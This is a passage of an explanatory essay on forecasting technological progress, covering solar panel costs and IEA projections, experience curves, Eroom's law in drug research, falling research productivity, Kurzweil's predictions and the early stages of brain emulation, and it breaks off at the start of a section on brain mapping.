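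Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, put the price of solar panels at $256 per watt of capacity in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 it had fallen by a factor of about 2,330, to $0.82, halving roughly every five years. Since 1980 the price has fallen by an average of about 10 percent a year, but it rose for several years in the 2000s, when silicon was scarce. A forecaster in 2008 who looked only at the latest figures would have expected panels to get more expensive.

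By 2024 Chinese exporters were selling panels for roughly ten cents a watt. Costs have probably fallen less than prices, because many of these companies were selling at a loss. Business Today's *India saved $100 billion on fossil fuel imports in last 15 years* reports that over 90 percent of the major Chinese manufacturers lost money in 2026.

The world had about 23 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity at the end of 2009. PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* reports that the total reached about 2,800 GW by the end of 2025, based on IEA figures, so capacity doubled about every 2.3 years. The IEA counted 605 GW of new capacity in 2025 alone, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). The trade body SolarPower Europe counted 664 GW for the same year, about a tenth more.

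### What the agency projected

In the central scenario of the 2009 *World Energy Outlook*, the IEA's main annual report, solar capacity reaches 244 GW by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016 and had more than eleven times as much by the end of 2025.

We can compare this record with two simple extrapolations from 2009. Companies installed about 7 GW that year, and total capacity had grown by around 40 percent a year over the previous decade. Adding 7 GW every year gives 135 GW for the end of 2025, about a twentieth of the actual figure. Growth of 40 percent a year gives about 5,000 GW, 1.8 times the actual figure. The exponential forecast was much closer, but it would be far too high by 2030, when it reaches 27,000 GW.

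The agency's error was specific to fast-growing technologies. A review of every *World Energy Outlook* from 1993 to 2022, described in pv magazine, found that projections of total energy demand were largely accurate but those for solar were far too low. Energy demand grew by 1.3 percent in 2025. At that rate, demand would rise 26 percent over twenty years if growth were linear and 29 percent if it were exponential, so a forecaster who assumes linear growth can predict demand well and still greatly underestimate solar.

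Commercial forecasters made similar mistakes. In 2019 the research company BloombergNEF forecast 124 to 157 GW of new solar capacity for 2021. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that the company later raised the range to 160 to 209 GW.

The agency's recent projections are much higher, but they still show little growth in yearly installations.

| IEA report | Projection | Result so far |
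|---|---|---|
| *World Energy Outlook 2009* | 244 GW in total by 2030 | Passed in 2016 |
| *World Energy Outlook 2024* | Solar output quadruples by 2030 | Output up 27% in 2025, above the 22% a year needed |
| *Renewables 2025* | Nearly 600 GW added in 2025 | 605 GW |
| *World Energy Outlook 2025* | Average of 540 to 650 GW a year to 2035 | 605 GW in 2025 |
| *Renewables 2026* | About 3,600 GW added from 2026 to 2031 | Too early to judge |
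| *World Energy Outlook 2026* | About 600 GW a year to 2040 | Too early to judge |

These figures come from Evans and Viisainen's *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* (2024), pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025), TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*, Solarserver's *IEA erwartet Zubau der Photovoltaik bis 2031 um 3.600 Gigawatt* (2026) and the blogger Cremieux's *Predicting Solar*.

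The 2026 *Outlook* also projects nearly linear growth in solar electricity output. According to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035*, solar panels produced 2,723 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025. The agency projects that this will rise to 8,347 TWh by 2035 under policies already in force, or 9,381 TWh if governments also carry out the policies they have announced. Output rose by about 600 TWh in 2025, and ten more increases of that size would bring it to 8,723 TWh, between the two projections.

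Assuming constant percentage growth instead gives an equally doubtful answer. At 27 percent a year, solar output would reach about 30,000 TWh in 2035, roughly two-thirds of the electricity the agency expects the world to generate. Panels produce nothing at night, so this would require an enormous expansion of storage and power lines in ten years.

The latest installation figures also count against simple exponential growth. Cremieux reports that China connected 111 GW in the first nine months of 2026, 54 percent less than a year earlier, when developers were hurrying to finish projects before pricing rules changed. He estimates that the world will install 515 GW in 2026, down from his count of 634 GW for 2025. A simple trend rule would have predicted 772 GW. If his estimate is right, this will be the first large fall since the industry began growing rapidly, and even the agency's flat forecast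 will have been too high.

### Scenarios and forecasts

The IEA regularly tells its critics that the scenarios in the *World Energy Outlook* are not forecasts. Each one shows what would follow from a stated set of policies. The Current Policies Scenario includes only laws and regulations already in place. According to pv magazine, yearly solar installations in the 2025 edition of this scenario stall at around the 2024 level, mostly because power grids struggle to absorb more solar electricity.

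This is a reasonable defence against part of the criticism. Governments have adopted many new solar policies since 2009, and a scenario that excludes future policies will be too low whenever governments add more support. The stall in the 2025 scenario also rests on a stated claim about grids, so it cannot be dismissed as a failure to understand compounding.

Cremieux objects that the scenarios keep resembling a forecast that next year will be like last year, and that the agency's forecasts, published separately in its *Renewables* reports, have done little better. The *Renewables 2025* figure for 2025 was almost exactly right, but the agency published it in October, when most of the year was over. Its longer forecasts, published in 2025 and 2026, both average about 600 GW of installations a year over six years. The agency does expect installations to level off, and its disclaimer about scenarios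 does not apply to these forecasts.

To predict new capacity one or two years ahead, forecasters can count the plants that developers plan to build instead of extending a curve. Cremieux tried thirteen forecasting rules on US construction plans for solar, wind, battery and gas plants. All of them missed, but projecting from the previous year missed by much more than counting planned plants. But counting plans depends on good records. British planning permissions implied 17 GW of new solar capacity in 2025, but developers built less than 1 GW.

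### The experience curve

The aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed the experience curve in 1936. Its formula is:

cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−b)

Here a is the cost when cumulative production equals one unit of the chosen measure, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. Doubling cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If the cost falls 20 percent per doubling, 2^(−b) equals 0.8 and b is about 0.322.

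Suppose an industry has made 1 GW of solar panels and they cost $5 a watt, so a is 5 when production is in gigawatts. When the industry has made 1,000 GW, the cost will be 5 × 1,000^(−0.322), or about $0.54 a watt. Growing from 1 GW to 1,000 GW takes about ten doublings. The first adds 1 GW, and the last adds about 500 GW.

The economist Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that this curve turns into Moore's law if production grows exponentially. If cumulative production starts at P and grows at a rate g, the formula becomes

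cost = a × (P e^(gt))^(−b) = (a P^(−b)) × e^(−bgt)

The cost then falls exponentially with time, at the rate b × g. If it falls 20 percent with each doubling, and a doubling takes three years, it falls 7.2 percent a year.

A decade of flat solar installations would be a useful test of the two laws, because their forecasts differ when production stops growing exponentially. If companies install 600 GW a year for the next ten years, as the IEA expects, cumulative capacity will rise from 2,800 to 8,800 GW, which is 1.65 doublings. The cost would fall by 31 percent if panels follow the 20 percent curve, and by 52 percent if it keeps falling by 7.2 percent a year regardless of production.

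The difference matters to governments. If costs fall simply as time passes, a country that subsidises expensive early panels gains little except having them sooner, and could save money by waiting. If producing more panels lowers costs, subsidies such as Germany's in the 2000s helped make panels cheap for everyone who bought them later. The correlation between cost and production doesn't show which explanation is right, because lower prices also lead people to buy more panels. Something else, such as research or cheaper materials, could also have caused both the lower costs and the higher production.

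### Rival laws on 62 technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. The method was hindcasting, which means fitting a formula only to data from before a chosen past date, then checking its predictions against later years.

| Formula | What determines cost | Result |
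|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best forecasts |
| Wright with a lag | Cumulative production a year earlier | Similar to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Slightly worse, mainly over long periods |
| Goddard | Production in the current year | Worse over short periods |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and current production | Worse over long periods |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Large, erratic errors |

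The Nordhaus formula matched past data well but predicted poorly, so Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. The formula is meant to separate the effects of time and production, but the data contain too little information to do this. In almost every case production grew roughly exponentially, as Sahal's explanation requires. Goddard's formula did nearly as well as Wright's over long periods, which suggests that large factories account for much of what people attribute to accumulated experience.

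Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. A later test in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found that the formulas had similar errors. When Moore's law predicted too much progress for a technology, Wright's law usually did too, and by a similar amount.

Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues also forecast that electricity from household solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 (with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents) and 2 cents in 2030 (0.4 to 11 cents). The range widens from a factor of two either way to a factor of about five. Electricity from large solar farms fell to about 6 cents on average by 2020, but electricity from household systems in the United States still cost well above 12 cents. Panel prices had fallen faster than the costs of the labour, wiring and permits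 needed to install them.

### How the error grows

A forecast is more useful if we know how wrong it is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond worked this out by treating each technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year, the logarithm of the cost changes by a steady amount, μ, plus a random shock:

log cost next year = log cost this year + μ + shock

Earlier researchers had usually fitted a line to the data and treated departures from it as temporary. In a random walk, however, shocks persist. If a silicon shortage raises the price by 20 percent, the next forecast starts from the higher price and includes no expected return to the old line.

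If the shocks have a typical size K, and the forecaster estimates μ from m past yearly changes, the expected squared error after τ years is approximately

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from new shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from the error in the estimated trend, which the forecaster repeats every year. The next table gives the value of the bracket for a short and a long record.

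| Years ahead (τ) | 5 past changes | 33 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 30 | 13 |
| 20 | 100 | 32 |

The typical error is K times the square root of these numbers. With five past changes, the typical error of a forecast twenty years ahead is about nine times that of a forecast one year ahead, on a logarithmic scale. A longer record reduces the error from misestimating the trend, but not the error from future shocks.

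Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to twenty years ahead. Errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because a good or bad year tends to carry over into the next. They added a correction for this. Forecasts based on longer records were more accurate than those based only on recent data, up to the sixteen past changes the researchers could test properly.

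They found no clear bias over periods of up to eleven years. Over longer periods, progress tended to be slightly slower than the trend predicted, although they had fewer cases to judge from. This is evidence against a general rule that forecasters expect too little. People who extend an exponential trend have already allowed for compounding.

Technologies that improve quickly are also less predictable. A typical yearly shock changes the cost of DNA sequencing by a factor of about 2.3, but changes the cost of American milk by only about 2 percent. The exponential trends that attract the most attention therefore tend to have the widest range of possible outcomes.

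Farmer and Lafond expected solar panel prices to keep falling by 10 percent a year, but gave a 5 percent chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Their formula gives a middle estimate of 15 cents a watt for 2030, in 2013 money, with a 95 percent range of 2 cents to $1.18. For 2024 it gives 27 cents, with a range of 6 cents to $1.28. The Chinese export price of 10 cents was about 7 cents in 2013 money, just inside the range. Average prices elsewhere were higher and closer to the middle estimate.

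### Forecasts for the energy system

These methods became part of an argument about the cost of replacing fossil fuels. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of solar costs from the large economic models used in climate policy. On average, the modellers expected the cost of a solar installation to fall by 2.6 percent a year from 2010 to 2020, and every projection was below 6 percent. The cost actually fell by about 15 percent a year, which adds up to 80 percent over ten years, compared with 23 percent at the average projected rate.

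Way and colleagues tested their forecasting methods on past data for more than 50 technologies, then forecast the costs of solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. The forecasts give a range of costs for any amount of deployment, and the researchers used these ranges to compare three futures for the energy system. They concluded that replacing fossil fuels quickly would probably save trillions of dollars compared with continuing to use them, even without counting the damage from climate change.

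An earlier version of the work found that a slower transition would cost more and that one based on nuclear power would cost far more. These results depend on the experience curve being causal, so that building more panels makes them cheaper. If solar costs instead fall over time regardless of how many panels are built, a slow transition could benefit from cheaper panels without the early spending, and moving quickly would lose part of its advantage.

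The cost forecasts depend on deployment, so a fair test has to use the amount of solar that companies actually built. Deployment has been fast so far, with solar output more than doubling from 2022 to 2025, but if installations stayed flat for a long period, deployment would follow the slower scenario and costs would fall less. Comparing today's prices only with the fast scenario would mix up errors about the technology with errors about how much people would buy.

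*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation, describes a 2021 test that compared expert judgements with models based on Moore's and Wright's laws for six energy technologies. All the methods tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall. For the models, this differs from the slight optimism that Farmer and Lafond found over long periods, probably because six technologies in one industry can share a run of unusually good years.

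Forecasting the spread of a technology is a separate problem from forecasting its cost. Wagenvoort (2026) agrees in *A brief exploration of S-curves* that energy forecasters have systematically underestimated the most important low-carbon technologies, but also finds biases in the usual ways of fitting S-curves.

### Technologies that did not get cheaper

Exponential improvement is common, but it is usually much slower than in computing. In Farmer and Lafond's data, only five of the 53 technologies improved by about 30 percent a year or more: transistors, computer memory, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. Nearly all the rest improved by 1 to 12 percent a year. At 7 percent, roughly the middle of the list, costs halve in about ten years, and a linear forecast can be accurate enough for short-term plans.

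The list also leaves out failures. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement was too small or irregular to be statistically clear, including petrol, crude oil, maize, cane sugar, gas-fired power and nuclear electricity. They wanted to study technologies that were improving, but they used the full record to choose them. A forecaster at the start would not have known which ones to leave out, and so would probably have made larger errors than the published ones.

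Products that failed early are missing from the data. Researchers gathered whatever records they could find, and Nagy and colleagues required at least ten consecutive years of both cost and production data, which a product that stayed expensive and soon left the market would rarely have. About three-quarters of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies were chemicals and metals, which people had been making on a large scale for years, so the results may not apply well to inventions still in the laboratory.

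Coal shows one reason why costs may not fall. Its price has fluctuated by a factor of about three over the past 150 years, with no long-term trend. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) distinguishes commodities such as coal from technologies, which engineers can keep redesigning. Better power plants made coal electricity cheaper for decades, but could not reduce its cost below the cost of the fuel.

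Fuel costs do not explain why nuclear power failed to get cheaper, because fuel is a small part of its cost. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, at about the time the first practical solar cells appeared. Since then, the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States has roughly doubled or tripled, even as companies built about a hundred reactors. Part of the increase paid for safer plants, because stricter rules changed what a plant had to include. Builders also assembled large plants on site, often to different designs, so they had fewer chances to repeat and improve the same work than a factory making millions of panels.

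Experts expected too much progress in nuclear power. Farmer and Lafond report that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. A planner in the late 1950s had no long cost record for either solar or nuclear power, and the experience curve would have given the same encouraging forecast for both.

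## Drug discovery and the rising cost of research

Drug research is the strongest counterexample to the law of accelerating returns. Its tools have improved about as fast as computers, yet the cost of each new medicine has risen for decades. Economists have found a similar pattern in other fields, where progress stays steady only because companies and governments keep hiring more researchers.

### Eroom's law

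In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), the analyst Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of industry research spending halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010. They called the trend Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

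Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* reports a hundredfold fall in the number of new drugs approved per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D spending, equivalent to halving every nine years for sixty years. Approvals moved between about 20 and 30 a year until around 2010 without falling overall, so nearly all of the decline came from spending, which must have grown by roughly 8 percent a year after inflation.

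Over the same period, most of the tools of drug discovery became far cheaper or faster. According to the 2012 paper, new methods in the 1980s and 1990s let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many compounds a year, and the cost of testing a compound against a protein fell tenfold after the mid-1990s. Anyone who forecast drug output from these trends would have expected a large increase in new medicines.

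Approval counts are a crude measure of output. They give a drug that extends life by a few weeks the same weight as a vaccine that ends a pandemic, and an approval today requires much more evidence than one in the 1960s. But financial measures show a similar decline. Scannell reports that the industry's profits were about twice its research spending in the early 1960s, and that the spending now exceeds the profits.

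### Why cheaper tools did not help

The 2012 paper proposed four causes, starting with the "better than the Beatles" problem. Songwriters would struggle if the Beatles' records were free, nobody ever tired of them, and every new song had to be better. Drug companies face this problem because old drugs become cheap when their patents expire but still work as well as before. Unbranded copies rose from a third of US prescriptions in 1994 to over 90 percent today, and they often sell for about a tenth of the original price. A company with a slightly better antidepressant or blood pressure pill therefore has little to gain, even if such pills are no harder to discover than before.

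Scannell and colleagues called the next cause the "cautious regulator" problem. Regulators tighten their rules after a drug causes harm and rarely loosen them again. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, the US Congress required companies to prove that their drugs worked. As with nuclear power, some of the extra cost paid for safety. Doctors in the 1950s could try new compounds on patients in ways that would horrify people now, and some of that period's high productivity depended on this freedom.

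The paper also described a "throw money at it" tendency. Because research had paid well in the past, companies added staff and projects to try to beat their rivals, which raised spending more than output.

The last cause was a bias towards basic research and brute force. Companies came to believe that understanding a disease's molecular mechanisms and testing huge numbers of compounds against a single protein would make drugs more likely to succeed in patients, but clinical trial results did not support this.

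Scannell has since developed this last point into an argument that the quality of laboratory tests matters much more than their number. Suppose a company tests N compounds and picks the one with the highest score. If r is the correlation between the test score and the real benefit to patients, and both follow a bell curve, then

expected benefit of the chosen compound = r × E(N)

Here E(N) is the average highest value among N random draws from a standard bell curve. It grows slowly, from 2.5 for 100 draws to 3.9 for 10,000. The next table gives the number of compounds a company would have to test for its best pick to be equally good on average.

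| Correlation with benefit to patients | Compounds to test |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 700 |
| 0.3 | 40,000 |
| 0.2 | About 3 billion |

In this example, a fall in the correlation from 0.5 to 0.3 cancels a 400-fold gain in the number of compounds tested. Scannell thinks something like this happened across the industry. Animal tests for bacterial infections and high blood pressure predicted human results well, so researchers found good drugs by using them. When those drugs became cheap, companies moved to diseases such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers, where the tests predict poorly. In 2018, companies had about 1,500 cancer compounds in human trials, chosen with tests that nearly everyone involved considered inadequate. A company that develops a better test also gains little from it, because competitors can copy the discovery once trials have confirmed it.

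For the same reason, Scannell expected AI to have only a modest effect on drug development in the near term. AI had progressed most in chemistry, which was rarely the slowest step, and the biological data available for training came from the same unreliable tests.

### The trend since 2010

Eroom's law stopped holding at about the time Scannell and colleagues named it. The FDA approved 50 new drugs in 2024 and 46 in 2025 (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, half for rare diseases*), against an average of 38 a year since 2007. If the old trend had continued, drugs per research dollar would have fallen by another factor of three between 2010 and 2025. With approvals close to double their earlier level, real spending would have had to rise nearly sixfold to keep to that trend, and it did not rise nearly that much.

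*Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry* shows how badly extrapolating a trend can mislead. As a deliberately absurd reply to Kurzweil, it extends Eroom's law to 2329, when a single new drug would cost more than the whole world produces.

The recovery is smaller than it looks from the number of approvals. Half of the drugs approved in 2025 were for rare diseases, defined in the United States as those affecting fewer than 200,000 people there. Many rare diseases come from a fault in one gene, so researchers can identify the right patients and build laboratory tests that predict human results well. Cheap DNA sequencing therefore did eventually help drug discovery, mostly where the biology was simple.

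Costs have also kept rising. The consultancy Deloitte estimates that large companies spent $1.19 billion per new drug in 2010 and $2.67 billion in 2025. After inflation, the cost rose by about half, so it is now doubling roughly every 25 years instead of every nine. Deloitte puts the yearly return on research at 7.0 percent in 2025, but only 2.9 percent without GLP-1 drugs, the new treatments for diabetes and obesity.

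Companies are also testing many more candidates than they used to. Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* reports that the number of drugs in development grew from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025. That is a fourfold increase, while approvals about doubled. The number in development then fell 3.9 percent by the start of 2026, partly because the firm that counts them changed its data collection.

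### More researchers for each doubling

Four economists looked for the same pattern elsewhere. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define research productivity as

research productivity = growth rate of the output / effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker, so a pay rise for scientists does not count as extra research effort.

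The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35 percent a year between 1971 and 2014, while the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell to an eighteenth of its earlier level, halving about every ten years.

Similarly, research effort on corn and soybean seeds rose more than twentyfold between 1969 and 2009, but yields grew at most about 2 percent a year.

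In medicine, Bloom and colleagues compared the years of life patients gained with the number of papers and clinical trials on each disease. Research productivity for heart disease and several cancers fell by a factor of 1.2 to 25.3, depending on the disease and the measure. For new drugs, productivity fell 11-fold from 1970 to 2007 and then partly recovered, much as in Scannell's series.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used, to estimate research productivity for the whole US economy. On this measure, research productivity fell 41-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. The paper concludes that the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

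### What steady growth required

These results bear directly on Kurzweil's feedback model. Bloom and colleagues describe progress with an equation of this kind, where A is the level of the technology and S the number of researchers:

growth rate of A = k × S × A^(−β)

If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers produces exponential growth forever. If β is positive, each advance makes the next percentage gain harder, and A grows at a steady rate g only if S grows at β × g. For chips, S grew by about 6.7 percent a year and A by 35 percent, so β is about 0.19.

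In Kurzweil's feedback equation, dW/dt = kW^p, this corresponds to a p of about 0.81, whereas he assumed 1. With the lower value, the equation implies that if the industry had kept its research staff at its 1971 size, transistor counts would have grown about 1,200-fold by 2014, instead of the actual 3 million-fold or so. The doubling time would have lengthened from two years to nearly eight.

Better tools helped engineers build the next generation of chips, as Kurzweil says, but were not enough to sustain the trend alone. His model also includes growing investment, which he treats as the reason growth accelerates. In Bloom and colleagues' data, however, the industry needed growing investment just to keep growth from slowing.

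A forecaster who extends Moore's law therefore assumes that research effort will keep growing. The world's population is growing by less than 1 percent a year, so another 18-fold rise would be hard to staff unless AI systems do much of the work.

### Objections to the measure

The most detailed critique comes from Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. They argue that the result depends on what counts as one idea. Research productivity fell 18-fold if each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, but rose about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, and the data fit both descriptions equally well.

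Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* makes a similar point more briefly, questioning why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. This objection is serious for the general question of whether good ideas are running out. It matters less for Kurzweil's law, which is a claim about percentage growth and so should be tested in percentages.

Guzey and colleagues also found that the studies measure ideas in different units. For chips and crops, an idea is a percentage gain, but for medicine it is a fixed number of years of life. They calculate that in one medical comparison, research productivity would fall 1.9-fold if ideas were measured in percentages and rise 1.2-fold under a logarithmic definition. The choice matters less for crops. Yields rose by similar amounts each year, so research productivity fell steeply even if an idea is a fixed number of extra bushels.

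The 18-fold figure is also uncertain. Chip companies do much research unrelated to chips, and Bloom and colleagues' own narrower count puts the rise in effort at eightfold. Guzey and colleagues show that this rise would become a fall if half of the remaining work concerned other semiconductor products, researchers were less talented on average, and older companies were less efficient. They do not believe this result and offer it only to show how imprecise the original estimate is. The assumptions about talent and efficiency would not help a forecaster much, because an industry with less talented staff or less efficient companies still needs more people to make the same progress.

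A deeper objection, based on Kurzweil's argument about successive S-curves, is that every narrow field eventually slows while new fields keep opening. Bloom and colleagues take this seriously and answer it with total factor productivity for the whole economy, but that measures innovation poorly. In the United States it fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on an Intel chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. The evidence that research gets harder is therefore good for individual fields but much weaker for science and technology as a whole.

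### The chart of milestones

Kurzweil's evidence for technology as a whole is a chart of milestones in his 2005 book. It begins with the origin of life and continues through the first complex cells, mammals, human speech, farming, writing, printing and the telephone to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each milestone occurred, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. With both axes on logarithmic scales, the points lie close to a straight line, and the time between milestones shrinks from well over a billion years to a few decades.

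Modis and other critics object that people who choose milestones pick too many from near their own time. In 1620, for example, the philosopher Francis Bacon named printing, gunpowder and the compass as the inventions that had changed the world, and all three had reached Europe within the previous five centuries.

A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose important changes have always happened at a steady rate, but the chance that someone lists one is inversely proportional to its age. The list will then contain as many changes from 100 to 1,000 years ago as from 10 to 100 years ago. The average gap between neighbouring milestones will be proportional to their age, which gives a straight line on Kurzweil's chart even without acceleration.

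Kurzweil answers that fifteen lists from different sources show the same pattern. Modis objects that the lists were not independent. Even if they were, their agreement would not remove this bias, because their compilers all lived at about the same time. The compilers also had to decide whether the evolution of mammals and the personal computer are events of the same size, and there is no common unit for comparing them.

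Some acceleration over the very long run is hard to deny, since stone tools changed little for hundreds of thousands of years and technology since 1800 has changed far faster. But the chart cannot establish that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and measures that do not depend on choosing milestones do not support such a doubling in recent times. According to figures from Guzey and colleagues, US life expectancy rose by 0.38 years per year from 1900 to 1949 but by only 0.18 from 1950 to 2010. Total factor productivity rose in roughly a straight line between 1950 and 2014. Both measures are imperfect (life expectancy, for example, rises more when an infant is saved than when an old person is), but a rate of progress that doubled every decade would have risen 64-fold between 1950 and 2010.

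### Watson, Kurzweil and weight-loss drugs

At the 2003 conference, Watson predicted that drugs letting people eat freely and stay slim would take fifty years, and Kurzweil predicted five to ten. We can now check these forecasts, which put the drugs' arrival in 2053 for Watson and between 2008 and 2013 for Kurzweil. We know the exchange mainly from Kurzweil's account.

Researchers at the Joslin Diabetes Center in Boston bred mice whose fat cells lacked the insulin receptor, the protein through which insulin signals those cells to store fat. The mice ate a great deal, stayed slim and lived about 20 percent longer. Kurzweil expected companies to produce the same effect in people by using RNA interference, in which short pieces of RNA stop a cell from making a particular protein. He wrote in 2006 that five companies were rushing to bring such a treatment to market.

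None of them succeeded. The first drug to use RNA interference reached US patients in 2018 and treats a rare nerve disease by acting on the liver, which is much easier to reach than fat tissue. By 2025 companies were testing such drugs for obesity, but these drugs targeted other genes and were still in early trials.

The drugs that did work use a different mechanism. In June 2021 the FDA approved semaglutide for obesity under the name Wegovy. It imitates GLP-1, a gut hormone released after meals that acts on the brain to reduce appetite and slows the emptying of the stomach. In the main trial, people who took it lost about 15 percent of their weight in 68 weeks, compared with 2.4 percent on a placebo. Tirzepatide, which also imitates a second hormone, followed in 2023 and produced losses of about 20 percent at the highest dose.

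These drugs reduce appetite, so they do not let people eat freely without gaining weight, and most patients regain much of the lost weight after stopping treatment. How well each man did therefore depends on what we count as success.

| Standard | Reached | Kurzweil (2008 to 2013) | Watson (2053) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss of about 10% | 2012, with a combination of two older drugs | Correct | 41 years too late |
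| Average loss of about 15% | 2021 | 8 to 13 years too early | 32 years too late |
| Eating freely without gaining weight | Not by October 2026 | At least 13 years too early | Still open |

The middle standard is probably the fairest, because it describes the first drugs that changed how doctors treat obesity. Semaglutide arrived 18 years after the conference. Watson's estimate of fifty years was 2.8 times too long, and Kurzweil's of five to ten years was 1.8 to 3.6 times too short, so their errors were proportionally about equal. If Watson meant fifty years only as an outer limit, he was right by this standard.

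Kurzweil was right that an effective drug could arrive long before 2053, but he treated a result in mice as if most of the work were done. At the time of the conference, a company was already testing a GLP-1 drug for diabetes in large human trials, and the FDA approved it in 2005. Researchers spent the next 16 years making versions that lasted longer in the body, finding doses that patients could tolerate, and running trials that each took more than a year to measure lasting weight loss.

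## Brain mapping and brain emulation

Kurzweil expected brain mapping to repeat the history of the Human Genome Project. In his 2001 essay, he argued that researchers could already slice a frozen brain and image it layer by layer. They lacked only speed, which the law of accelerating returns would provide "just as it did for the human genome scan". For living brains, he expected that by about 2030 billions of robots the size of blood cells would travel through the capillaries and record every connection from close up. He forecast complete maps of the human brain's neurons and synapses (the contacts between neurons) by the third decade of the century, which ends in 2030.

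By October 2026, researchers had mapped about a cubic millimetre of human brain at this level of detail, less than a millionth of the whole. Nobody has built a robot that can scan neurons from inside a capillary. Kurzweil's dates are almost certainly wrong. But the Human Genome Project also looked far from finished for most of its run, so the growth rate of brain mapping matters more than the share mapped so far.

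### What an emulation needs

Kurzweil wanted brain maps partly so that engineers could copy the brain's methods into AI. He thought this would not require mapping every connection, because the instructions for building a brain fit into about 100 million bytes of DNA and so must produce many repeated circuits. Whole brain emulation requires much more detail. In their roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) distinguish it from simulation, which only has to reproduce the brain's outward behaviour. An emulation also reproduces the internal processes that cause that behaviour.

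*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) compares an emulation of a person's brain with a language model trained on that person's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that is not in the diary, the model would probably invent one, while the emulation would retrieve the actual memory or find that there was none.

An emulation needs a map of the brain's structure, recordings of its activity, and a model that runs on a computer. The map, or connectome, shows which neurons connect to each other. The recordings show how neurons respond to signals, which lets researchers set the model's parameters and check its predictions. Sandberg and Bostrom argued that researchers could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces thought, if they had a full list of its parts and connections and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment.

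Nobody knows how detailed a model of the brain has to be to emulate it. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) therefore considered several levels of detail, and estimated the computing power each would need and the year when a $1 million computer would provide it.

| Level of detail | Operations per second | Year for $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Simple neurons that send pulses | 10^18 | 2019 |
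| Electrical behaviour of each neuron's parts | 10^22 | 2033 |
| Concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 | 2044 |
| Concentrations of proteins | 10^26 | 2048 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 | 2111 |

Most workshop participants expected emulation to require something near the second level, and the roadmap concluded that human emulation would in that case be possible before the middle of the century. Its hardware dates were somewhat early. At late 2025 prices for AI chips, $1 million bought about 9 × 10^16 operations per second, an eleventh of what the roadmap forecast by 2019. A larger budget can make up for this. Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre, can perform about 1.5 × 10^21 low-precision operations per second, which is far more than the first level requires and about a seventh of what the second requires.

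The roadmap gave much less detail on how to turn a brain map into a working model. In *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), an interview published by the AI research institute MIRI, the neuroscientist Randal Koene said that the people involved mostly agreed it was not a real roadmap. Koene, who had attended the workshop, complained that the report dealt almost entirely with collecting structural data. It did not explain how researchers would work out what an unknown system does from its inputs and outputs.

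### From tissue to wiring diagram

To map a brain, researchers treat it with chemicals that preserve its structure, then cut it into slices tens of nanometres (billionths of a metre) thick. An electron microscope photographs each slice. Software aligns the images and traces the outline of every neuron from one slice to the next.

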